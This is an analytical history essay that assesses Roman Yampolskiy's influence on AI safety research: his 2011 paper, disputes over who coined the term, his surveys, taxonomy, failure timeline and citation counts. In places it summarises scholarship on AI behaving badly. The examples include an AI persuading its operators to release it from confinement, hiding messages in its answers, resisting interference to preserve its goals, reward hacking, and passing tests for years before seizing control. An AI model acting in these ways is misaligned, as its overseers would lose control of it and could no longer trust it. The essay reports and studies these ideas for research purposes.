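# Roman Yampolskiy's influence on AI safety as an academic field

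## Research on AI risk around 2011, and how Yampolskiy came to it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, came to AI risk from computer security and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2011. He has published surveys of the research, edited books about it, and argued that people cannot keep control of an AI system far more intelligent than they are. In *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), a profile for the university's news site, staff writer Betty Coffman credits him with coining the term "AI safety" and counts him among the first computer scientists to do formal research on it. Universities praise their own professors, so these claims need checking against independent sources, starting with who else was already working on the subject.

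AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. The harm ranges from accidents with products already on sale, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, to human extinction. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on extinction-level risks from AI, leaves open whether those values are a person's, an institution's or those of humanity as a whole. In *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Yampolskiy said that "alignment" was a new name for wanting a safe and secure system, and that the term added nothing about how to get one.

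A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One proposed route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself, or designs successors, and becomes more capable with each round. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

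### Who studied the dangers before 2011

People worried about such machines long before the computer industry existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the web forum Less Wrong, starts with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy machines before machines replaced them. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. By 1970 Good had explained that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also proposed an association to study the problem, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

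In 2000, thirty years after that proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute initially aimed to build advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky planned a "Friendly AI" whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would revise its idea of friendliness as it gained experience. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and worked only on safety, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when.

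The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His best-known illustration is an AI system whose trivial goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued more generally that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. These arguments, which nobody could yet test on a real system, drew on decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, and treated a future AI as an agent that picks whichever action best serves its goal.

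Mainstream AI researchers looked at the question in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on long-term AI futures while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

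The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs did not explain why, beyond remarking that AI researchers found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

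Yet the same panelists agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some of them wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate its likelihood. This was close to a call for AI safety research, and it came two years before Yampolskiy's 2011 paper, from people with far more standing in the field than he had.

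### Why so little came from computer science departments

About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He attributed the later shift in opinion to progress in machine perception. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could, because robots could barely see or hear. Once machine perception began to work, helped by much larger neural networks, a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds about how near human-level AI might be.

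Yampolskiy gave a less flattering explanation in another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021). He put much of the indifference down to motivated reasoning, since people whose jobs and prestige depend on AI research do not want to hear that it is dangerous. He added that researchers who had seen decades of slow progress expected another "AI winter", a period when funding collapses after broken promises. The second reason fits the record better, because AI researchers had as much at stake in their careers when Selman saw opinion shift as they had in 2009, but by then the systems worked.

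Computer scientists studying AI risk also had little to build or measure. Most of the work was argument about machines that did not exist, and many of the people doing it came from other disciplines. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that colleagues from philosophy, economics and political science often lacked the tools to see AI safety as a computer science problem.

One neighbouring specialty, machine ethics, did have an academic footing. It studies how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. A machine ethicist might ask which moral theory a robot should follow and how to program it. In 2009, Wallach and Allen published a book on "artificial moral agents" with Oxford University Press. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), a post on the book's companion blog, passed on news of the panel.

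Yampolskiy thinks machine ethics is the wrong way to make AI safe. He told Lucas Perry in a 2018 interview that philosophers have argued about ethics for millennia without agreeing, and that every moral system has edge cases that backfire: a machine trying to prevent human suffering might conclude that there should be no humans. A machine that made its own moral decisions would also reach conclusions that people had not foreseen and might not like. Perry replied that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out the ethics of whoever gave the orders, so somebody has to settle the moral questions eventually. Yampolskiy granted that he had no solution. His objection is a reason not to rely on machine ethics for safety, but it doesn't answer Perry's point.

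### From poker bots to superintelligence

Yampolskiy trained in detecting computer intruders. He took a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology, then moved to the University at Buffalo for a doctorate on a four-year National Science Foundation fellowship. While there, he and his supervisor, Venu Govindaraju, surveyed the literature on computer security, from attackers and software bugs to the systems that detect break-ins (Yampolskiy and Govindaraju, 2007).

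Yampolskiy's 2008 dissertation combined intrusion detection with behavioural biometrics, which means recognising people by how they act instead of by a fingerprint or an iris. He tested the approach on online poker, building a system that profiled a player's strategy and compared later play against the profile, so that a mismatch could expose an impostor. The system worked much better once he added information about the context of each move. He then studied whether artificial profiles could fool such a system. He also extended the method from people to software, and designed a test to keep poker-playing programs, or bots, out of the game. In 2018 he said that the poker sites had been full of bots and that he had run a few himself.

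Yampolskiy became an assistant professor at Louisville's engineering school in August 2008 and founded the Cyber Security Lab there the same year. His students mostly worked on established branches of security such as forensics and cryptography. An early biography on the website of SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, lists his interests as biometrics, digital forensics, pattern recognition, neural networks, games and a few others. He had more than 50 publications by then, but the list does not include AI safety, which he added on his later faculty page.

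By his own account, Yampolskiy's work on bots led naturally to AI risk. He wondered whether security could keep up if bots kept getting more capable, and that question led him to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and then to superintelligence. People often make their careers sound tidier when they describe them ten years later, but his dissertation supports this account, since he was already working on how to recognise and exclude artificial agents in 2008.

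On the same faculty page, Yampolskiy describes himself as a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute and a research advisor to MIRI. In the 2018 interview, he credited Yudkowsky and others with starting the work on how varied possible minds could be and on why an intelligent machine need not share any human goals. Yampolskiy applied a security researcher's methods to a question they had framed.

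### The habit of expecting defences to fail

Security researchers judge a system by what a determined attacker could make it do. The attacker needs to find only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. If a system has 100 independent weak points and each defence holds 99% of the time, all of them hold only about 37% of the time. Researchers therefore assume that some defence will fail, attack their own designs to find out which, and add more layers behind it.

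Yampolskiy applied this way of thinking to AI almost unchanged. A safety mechanism is itself a target, because someone could release a well-aligned system, he told Perry, and somebody else could then flip a few bits and get the exact opposite. Two programs that are safe on their own can have a back door once they are joined, and a patch that closes one hole often opens another. Even a mathematical proof gives limited assurance, because it rules out only the escape method its author had in mind. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, gave an example from ordinary computing, in which attackers can compromise logically flawless software by rapidly flipping bits in a computer's hardware until neighbouring bits flip too.

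The same background shaped his view of "boxing", or confining an AI to a sealed computer. Experts already study viruses on machines with no network connection, and Yampolskiy considers the technique useful for testing an AI that is still learning. He does not expect it to contain a system more intelligent than its operators, because the system could persuade one of them to let it out. The AAAI panelists had also discussed malicious software that learns about its victims, but they thought of it as a weapon that people would use, while Yampolskiy worried that the AI system itself might be the intruder.

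That step needs the extra premise that an AI system will behave like an opponent, because the attacker's advantage applies only if it does. Security research doesn't support this premise, but Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a system with almost any goal will resist interference. This part of Yampolskiy's case is therefore only as strong as their arguments.

Yampolskiy has himself pointed to another gap in the analogy, which is that ordinary security can tolerate failure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI* in 2024, he said that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on, whereas there would be no second attempt if a superintelligence escaped control. For a bank, assuming that security will sometimes fail means only moderate expense, but for superintelligence he treats the same assumption as a reason to doubt that anyone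 should build it at all. He started the research believing that control was possible and became pessimistic later.

### What would count as influence

Working on a problem early is weak evidence of having shaped a field. lukeprog concluded from his timeline that the main ideas about AI risk changed gradually as they passed between many people over decades, rather than coming from a few great men. He thought such histories were useful partly because they show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. By 2011 two institutes were already studying the dangers of advanced AI, and a panel of leading researchers had asked for more work on verifying complex systems. This research would have continued if Yampolskiy had kept working on poker, so his influence must be something other researchers would have lacked, or got much later, without him.

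Vocabulary can be evidence of a researcher's influence. If others use his term and can be shown to have got it from him, he has changed how they describe their work. The evidence is weaker for a phrase like "AI safety", which joins two common words that anybody might put together. Citations are easy to count but vary a great deal in what they mean. A mention in a list of background reading shows little influence, while a paper that applies someone's method or refutes his argument would have been different without him. Students matter if they stay in the field and go on to train others.

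A person can also influence a field by starting conferences, workshops and research programmes that survive the founder's departure. The AAAI panel had raised questions too large for a single meeting, so in 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that he had chosen a university as the most stable host. So that the study would not depend on him, a standing committee with rotating members would recruit a new group of experts every five years to write a report. His proposed topics included the loss of control of AI systems, about which his own panel had been very sceptical.

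## The 2011 paper and the claim that he coined "AI safety"

The claim that Yampolskiy named the field rests on an eight-page paper he presented at a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki, Greece, in October 2011. Springer printed it in 2013 as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. Yampolskiy argued that it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. He proposed a new science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement.

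He then expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute. The philosophy journal *Topoi* published the longer version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2013.

### The case against moral machines

Yampolskiy and Fox complained that most machine ethicists did little more than argue about which school of ethics to program, such as Kantian or utilitarian. They also objected that people disagree about ethics and that every moral code has gaps, which a machine more intelligent than its makers would find. Yampolskiy repeated both objections to Lucas Perry in 2018.

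A machine might pass a "moral Turing test" by predicting how people would answer moral questions, without wanting to act on the answers. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that law-abiding robots could live alongside people whatever the robots wanted. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and need each other's cooperation, and a superintelligence would have neither reason. They did not expect it to become kinder as it became more intelligent, because a system with a goal has a reason to protect that goal from change. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

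They wanted machines designed as tools, with no desire for freedom and no capacity to suffer, so that robot rights would have nothing to protect. They also argued that giving machines political rights would wreck a system designed for people, because software is easy to copy. This argument is about what to build, and it doesn't settle what people would owe a machine that could suffer, though they accepted that an AI modelled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it unethical.

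### What safety engineers would do

The new field's main task would be to define goals that help people and keep those goals intact each time the system redesigned itself. Until someone managed that, Yampolskiy and Fox recommended confinement as a stopgap, with people asking the system only "safe questions". For example, a scientist who has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, can safely ask a confined AI which to try first. The scientist invented both cures, so neither can be a trick to help the AI escape, and a wrong answer causes a delay of only three years. The reply needs only one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

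They also wanted review boards for AI research, like those that vet medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. They considered research on artificial general intelligence unethical unless careful safety design came first.

Their "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of rounds of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation of the system would produce a proof that it and any upgrade were safe, and outsiders could check the proof.

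### Whether such a proof is possible

Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, that a single bug would void the guarantee, and that a hardware fault could change a system already proved safe. Even tiny error rates add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an undetected unsafe change, the chance of at least one in 5,000 upgrades would be about 39%.

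A more basic obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. A system that could prove that sentence for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy.

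A self-improving AI would meet this problem when designing a successor that reasons the way it does. Approving the successor because it will take only actions it can prove safe would require the AI to trust its own methods of proof in general, which Löb's theorem rules out. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

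The theorem allows proofs of particular properties. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) mentioned the successful formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. That system has a fixed design and a narrow job. Yampolskiy's challenge concerned a system with neither, and he and Fox conceded that nobody yet knew how to prove that such a system would keep its goals. Their one hopeful point was that the AI itself would try to preserve its goals, which helps only if those goals were right to begin with. Yampolskiy later concluded that no such proof is possible.

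### Whether "safe" can do without ethics

A proof of safety also needs a definition of "safe". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, took theirs from safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for equipment such as car electronics. By their definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Deciding which risks are acceptable involves only modest value judgements. Engineers can agree that planes should not collide even if they disagree about moral philosophy.

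That is not enough for a superintelligence with wide powers. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), a companion paper for the same conference, Yampolskiy imagined telling such a machine to make everyone happy. It might surgically fix smiles onto people's faces or give everyone a daily cocktail of drugs. A rule against bodily injury would prevent the surgery but might allow a drug with no physical side effects. To exclude every such outcome, designers would have to specify what people value besides happiness and health.

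The version with Fox moved in this direction. The original challenge was to build systems that prove themselves safe, while the new one called for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". Yampolskiy and Fox wanted the systems' goals to reflect the whole range of human values at once. This brought them close to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and they used "Friendliness" as the technical term.

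But this revives their own objection to machine ethics. As Perry later pointed out to Yampolskiy, somebody still has to settle the moral questions. The best defence of their position is that people should do the moral reasoning in advance, and the machine should not improvise. That is sensible, but it makes ethics part of safety engineering, and the subtitle of the 2011 paper claims more than that. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted their safety engineers to know the latest work in machine ethics. In the companion paper, Yampolskiy called ethics for superintelligent machines "one of the most fruitful areas of research". The Singularity Institute's own writers also kept the older name. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm were still looking for a machine ethics that could cope with an intelligence explosion.

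### Who used the words first

The university's UofL News stated in a *Q&A* (2024) that Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation repeated the claim in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), when it gave him an award. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In February 2011, eight months before the Thessaloniki conference, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) was discussing the Singularity Institute's work with the institute's staff. Jasen Murray, commenting on the notes for the institute, wrote that he assumed "AI safety outreach" was also a significant goal. He did not explain the phrase, so he presumably expected readers to know it.

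The phrase may well be older, but no dated example from before 2011 has turned up so far in the institute's documents, on Less Wrong or on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies. Yampolskiy may still have been the first to use it in an academic publication. Nobody has proved or refuted this, and it is hard to search decades of conference papers for two such ordinary words.

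Very similar wording was already in use. Hibbard (2003) repeatedly wrote of "safe AI" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a message to SL4 and another mailing list. He argued that companies and governments would build the most powerful systems to serve their own interests, so only public pressure and regulation could make them safe. The institute replied by asking him to draft an enforceable regulation.

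Technical work had begun too. Yampolskiy and Fox credited Diana Gordon-Spears, who had been publishing since 1998 on how to keep adaptive software agents well behaved. In medicine, John Fox (not Yampolskiy's co-author) had published a book on AI in hazardous applications in 2000. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 interview by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Muehlhauser said that John Fox had spent many years studying AI safety issues.

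Yampolskiy has a better claim to having named the field of "AI safety engineering" than to having coined "AI safety". He and Fox announced the field's name with capital letters and quotation marks. In the next paragraph they referred to "AI safety research" without comment, as something that already had common themes, so they evidently did not think they were inventing the phrase "AI safety".

A few others later used the longer name. MIRI (2014) wrote about the groundwork for AI safety engineering, and *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) was a contribution to the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. MIRI could easily have got the phrase from Yampolskiy, who advised it. The workshop's organisers could have come up with it themselves, because they were applying safety engineering, an established profession, to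 AI.

### How the term spread

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by David Krueger, gives the most direct account of how the term "AI safety" became popular. Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, has long belonged to the community of researchers worried about human extinction. He thinks this community adopted the term around 2015 to make its work respectable by grouping it with uncontroversial problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The phrase already existed, so he can only be describing its wider adoption.

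His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They illustrated their five research problems with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner, cover up a mess instead of removing it, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. They wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

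This fits Krueger's explanation but does not prove what anybody intended. Amodei and colleagues justified their approach differently, saying that work on practical problems should help with both short-term and long-term risks. Krueger was close to the events, and they thanked him for detailed feedback, but he presents the motive as his own interpretation.

Their paper was widely read. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls its list of problems a commonly cited taxonomy. The 170 references in Amodei and colleagues' paper do not include Yampolskiy's 2011 paper, which would have been natural to cite if it had given the field its name. They knew his research, since they cited two of his other works, a 2014 paper on the security of AI systems' goals and a 2016 paper on containing advanced AI, written with James Babcock and Janos Kramar.

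"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described "AI safety" as a name often used in public discussions, and credited it to no one. It listed informal posts by Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the paper, as inspiration. It also cited a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had urged researchers to formalise the rule that robots must not harm people.

Burden et al. likewise associate the field's more standard vocabulary with the online communities and research centres that emerged in the 2000s, and they focus on Yudkowsky and Bostrom in their account of those years. The field would very probably have ended up with the same name without Yampolskiy. His early contribution was academic publication. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a Less Wrong post from the Singularity Institute's years, argued that good papers in computer science journals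 would persuade many researchers to take safety seriously, and that nobody had written them yet. The 2011 paper partly filled that gap, though it appeared in a philosophy volume that few machine learning researchers were likely to read.

The meaning of "safety" has since broadened. Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", a psychology term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Safety now often covers existential risk, systemic injustice such as biased hiring software, and milder harms such as a chatbot's effect on its user's mood. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from an international AI summit in 2023 had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

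Krueger describes people worried about extinction who broadened their subject to include car crashes, whereas Fearnley and Habli describe how engineers' concern with physical accidents grew to include extinction. Both accounts can be right because they follow different communities. Yampolskiy's 2011 paper is an early case of the change that Fearnley and Habli describe, because he borrowed the engineers' name for a problem about superintelligence. He also set a stricter standard than theirs by asking for proof of safety, whereas safety engineers ask whether a risk is acceptable because they can rarely eliminate it.

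### His other terms

Yampolskiy's other terms have been less successful. In 2008 he and Govindaraju coined "artimetrics" for methods of identifying robots, software agents and virtual avatars, much as biometrics identifies people. He and Fox later suggested the field as training for experts who would review AI systems, but all the work on artimetrics that they cited was by Yampolskiy and his co-authors. "Intellectology", his name for the study of all possible minds, is rarely used outside his own writing.

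Yampolskiy did not invent the more widely used term "AI-complete." Researchers had long used it for problems as hard as building general AI, by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science. Yampolskiy tried to define it precisely using the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. A problem would count as AI-complete if a program that solved it could also be used to pass the test.

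His "Singularity Paradox" was that people fear superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense, as in the example of forced smiles. The name did not catch on, though the problem became central to AI safety. Amodei and colleagues discussed a closely related problem, "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to satisfy its goal as literally stated. Their description is clearer, because a machine with common sense could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue the goal they had given it.

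## His surveys, edited books, workshops and students

After 2011, Yampolskiy spent much of his effort collecting and sorting other people's ideas about AI risk. The arguments at the time were scattered across institute reports, forum posts and conference papers, so even a good reading list helped newcomers.

### A survey of responses and a taxonomy of dangers

The most useful of these works is probably "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at MIRI. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published it in December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarised the reasons to expect catastrophic harm from artificial general intelligence, then sorted the proposed responses into three groups. Societies could regulate the research or give it up. Engineers could restrain a system from outside, for example by confining it, which Yampolskiy also wrote about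 in several other papers. Or they could design the system itself to be safe, by giving it human values or by building an "oracle" that only answers questions. Readers could look up a proposal for controlling AI and find out who had made it and what the objections were.

The survey dealt with solutions. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute partly funded, dealt with how a system might become dangerous in the first place. He distinguished dangers that arise before a system's release from those that arise afterwards, and separated four causes. That gives eight kinds of case:

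| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's deliberate act | A programmer sabotages the code | An owner orders a safe system to commit crimes |
| A design mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands an ambiguous command |
| The surroundings | Astronomers receive an alien signal that contains an AI program, and somebody runs it | A cosmic ray changes a bit in the hardware |
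| The system's own changes | A self-improving system abandons its built-in rules | The system passes every test for years, then seizes control |

The table works well as a checklist. For example, a company that has searched carefully for design mistakes before release has covered one of its eight boxes. But some boxes are much more plausible than others, and Yampolskiy discussed an AI hidden in junk DNA and a bug in the code in the same tone. He didn't estimate how likely each box was, so a newcomer could learn from the paper what might go wrong but not what to work on first.

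Yampolskiy argued that the most important problem in AI safety was AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, while most research at the time was about poor design. Sceptics said the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. He pointed out that this objection fails if a criminal or an army wants the system to be dangerous. He also thought such a system would be the hardest to defend against, because its maker could build in every other fault as well. This is a good argument that malicious AI could be the worst case, but not that malice is the most likely cause of a disaster. Other researchers were soon paying more attention to misuse. In 2018 Yampolskiy co-wrote the report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" with 25 others from universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

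### The timeline of AI failures

Both works were mostly about machines that did not exist yet. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), by Yampolskiy and "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, includes a timeline of AI failures that had already happened. The second author's name is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.

The timeline has 16 entries. It starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016 with a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. Other entries include a false warning of a nuclear attack in 1983, a factory robot that killed a man, and photo software that labelled black people as gorillas. Yampolskiy listed only the first failure of each kind and left out hacking. The sourcing is careless in places; the footnote for a 2010 stock market crash, for instance, links to an article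 about software that predicts crimes.

He claimed that the failures showed an exponential trend. Ten of the 16 date from 2015 and 2016, but he was writing in 2016 and relied heavily on news reports, so recent failures were the easiest to find. Far more AI systems were also in use by then. To show that AI was becoming less safe, he would have needed to compare the number of failures with the amount of use. The list also has some odd entries, such as a Go program that lost a single game to a world champion.

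He drew a general rule from these cases: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He used it to predict, among other things, that software for screening job applicants would be systematically biased. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. His prediction was good, but the rule is almost impossible to refute, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

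Much larger collections followed. Sean McGregor built the AI Incident Database with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. The database already held more than 1,000 reports, often several about the same incident, when McGregor (2020) described it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. A product manager planning a children's video service could search it to learn what had gone wrong at other companies.

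McGregor thanked five people for collecting many of the incidents, listing Yampolskiy first. He also credited Yampolskiy with submitting Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. That failure was already on the 2016 timeline. McGregor took his model from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying much safer, and from a public register of software vulnerabilities. When he discussed earlier lists of AI failures, he named three by other people and did not cite Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy supplied some of the database's contents, but it would almost certainly exist without him. The database is now one of the two best-known collections of its kind, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports growing use of it in research and governance.

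The database also provided a way to check his view about malice. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), he and a co-author went through the 92 incidents it then contained and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. They concluded that if those cases were representative, most AI failures were accidents. That counts against the taxonomy's emphasis for present-day systems, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, since one determined attacker might do more damage than many accidents.

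### Edited books, a special issue and workshops

Yampolskiy also edited other researchers' work. His main collection is *Artificial intelligence safety and security* (Yampolskiy, 2019). According to its abstract, no similar book covered the technical side of the subject from a computer science perspective, and the competing books were philosophical works for general readers.

The book's 28 chapters come from a mix of writers. The first part mostly reprints well-known pieces, and its contributors include Bostrom and Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. One chapter came from industry researchers, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google and OpenAI, who showed that slightly altered images could fool a classifier even after being printed and photographed. Most of the writers in the second part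 were university academics, and several of them wrote about ethics or international politics. The book was valuable mainly because it brought people who rarely published together into one academic volume. It is a poor guide to current systems because it appeared before large language models became the main subject of AI safety research.

Two years earlier, Yampolskiy had been one of four editors of *The Technological Singularity*, a Springer volume. One chapter was Soares and Benya Fallenstein's research agenda for MIRI, which had first appeared as an institute report. Republishing it helped modestly, because academics are often reluctant to cite an institute's own reports. Later reviewers cited the agenda from the Springer book.

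He also helped edit the journal *Informatica*'s 2017 special issue on superintelligence. His role in the main AI safety workshops seems to have been smaller. *Roman V. Yampolskiy*, a publication list based on the computer science bibliography DBLP, includes one paper at an AI safety workshop of the AAAI conference in 2019 and four at the 2021 workshop of IJCAI, another large AI conference. These entries make him a regular contributor, but they don't show that he organised either series.

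### Students

Yampolskiy's record with doctoral students is thin, though he is evidently a popular teacher. His bepress profile page, *roman yampolskiy*, lists a Distinguished Teaching Professor award from 2015 and several years as a favourite of Louisville's students. It lists two courses in programming, one in artificial intelligence and one of independent study, but none devoted to AI safety. The page mentions a prize that one of his master's students won in 2012 but names no doctoral students.

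We have not yet found a doctoral student of Yampolskiy's who wrote on AI safety and then stayed in the field. Many of his publications have co-authors, but these were often people from outside the University of Louisville, such as Fox and Sotala. If he had trained a group of AI safety researchers there, some of them should be easy to find by now.

### What his publication and citation counts measure

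The DBLP-based list had at least 144 papers by Yampolskiy in December 2025. It counts a preprint and its published version as two papers, so the taxonomy appears twice. But it leaves out the survey with Sotala and the 2013 paper with Fox, presumably because DBLP does not cover the physics and philosophy journals that published them.

Judging by their titles, only about 40 of the 144 papers on the list are about AI safety, or somewhat more if his papers on AI ethics and the nature of intelligence are included. Most of the rest concern biometrics, security, or algorithms for puzzles and optimisation. None of the papers from before 2011 is about AI safety. Neither are any of the 23 from 2012, the year after he called for a new science of AI safety engineering. Their subjects include recognising the faces of avatars, solving Sudoku and hiding data in DNA. AI safety becomes one of his main subjects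 on this list only in 2015.

Yampolskiy's citation total therefore combines his work in biometrics and AI safety. When a biometrics researcher cites his 2008 survey of behavioural biometrics, the total rises, but this has nothing to do with his standing in AI safety.

Self-citation inflates such totals further. In the 2016 timeline, Yampolskiy credited himself with coining "AI safety", though he allowed that others might have used the phrase informally. To document his work on the subject, he cited eight of his own papers in a single sentence. An author who publishes ten papers a year and cites eight earlier ones in each adds 80 citations a year, even if nobody else reads them. This isn't improper, since researchers have to cite the work they build on, but a total meant to show influence on other people should exclude self-citations and those from regular co-authors.

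### Prominent in one review, absent from a history

Yampolskiy's biography on the website of Closer To Truth, a television series about science and philosophy, calls his work "foundational in the field". Academic reviewers disagree about how much he matters.

Yampolskiy looks important in *AI safety* (2020), by Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb. He co-wrote three of the eight general surveys of AI safety that it lists. The paper was an early attempt to study the field by counting its publications, authors and citations, a method called bibliometrics. The researchers searched three databases for phrases such as "safe AI", "reward hacking" and "adversarial examples", and found a marked increase in research since 2015. Work on making AI systems' decisions understandable to people contributed most to the increase.

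Three out of eight overstates his share. The survey with Sotala belongs on such a list, but the paper with Fox proposes a new field, and the third, with Peter Scott, classifies AI failures by features such as their cause, the scale of the harm and whether anyone could have prevented them. Juric and colleagues also cited Yampolskiy's work on the limits of explanation when they questioned the long-term value of explainable AI on the grounds that a system might give plausible but false explanations. Brcic later wrote a survey of impossibility results in AI with Yampolskiy.

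Burden et al., by contrast, do not name Yampolskiy in the text or notes of their history. After Yudkowsky and Bostrom, they move on to machine learning research, including iterated amplification and debate. Iterated amplification involves breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check, training AI systems on the pieces and combining the results. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. Burden et al. attribute much of the field's recent growth to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the success of deep learning.

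The two findings are compatible, because someone can write a field's surveys without changing its direction, which is what a history of ideas records. Sotala and Yampolskiy made other people's proposals easier to find, and a historian who finds a proposal that way will normally credit the person who made it. In 2016 Yampolskiy estimated that only about 100 people worldwide were working fully on AI safety, and one productive author can write a large share of the overviews in a field that small. His own output on the subject grew in the same year as everyone else's, so he seems less the cause of the growth than an early arrival whose work expanded along with the field.

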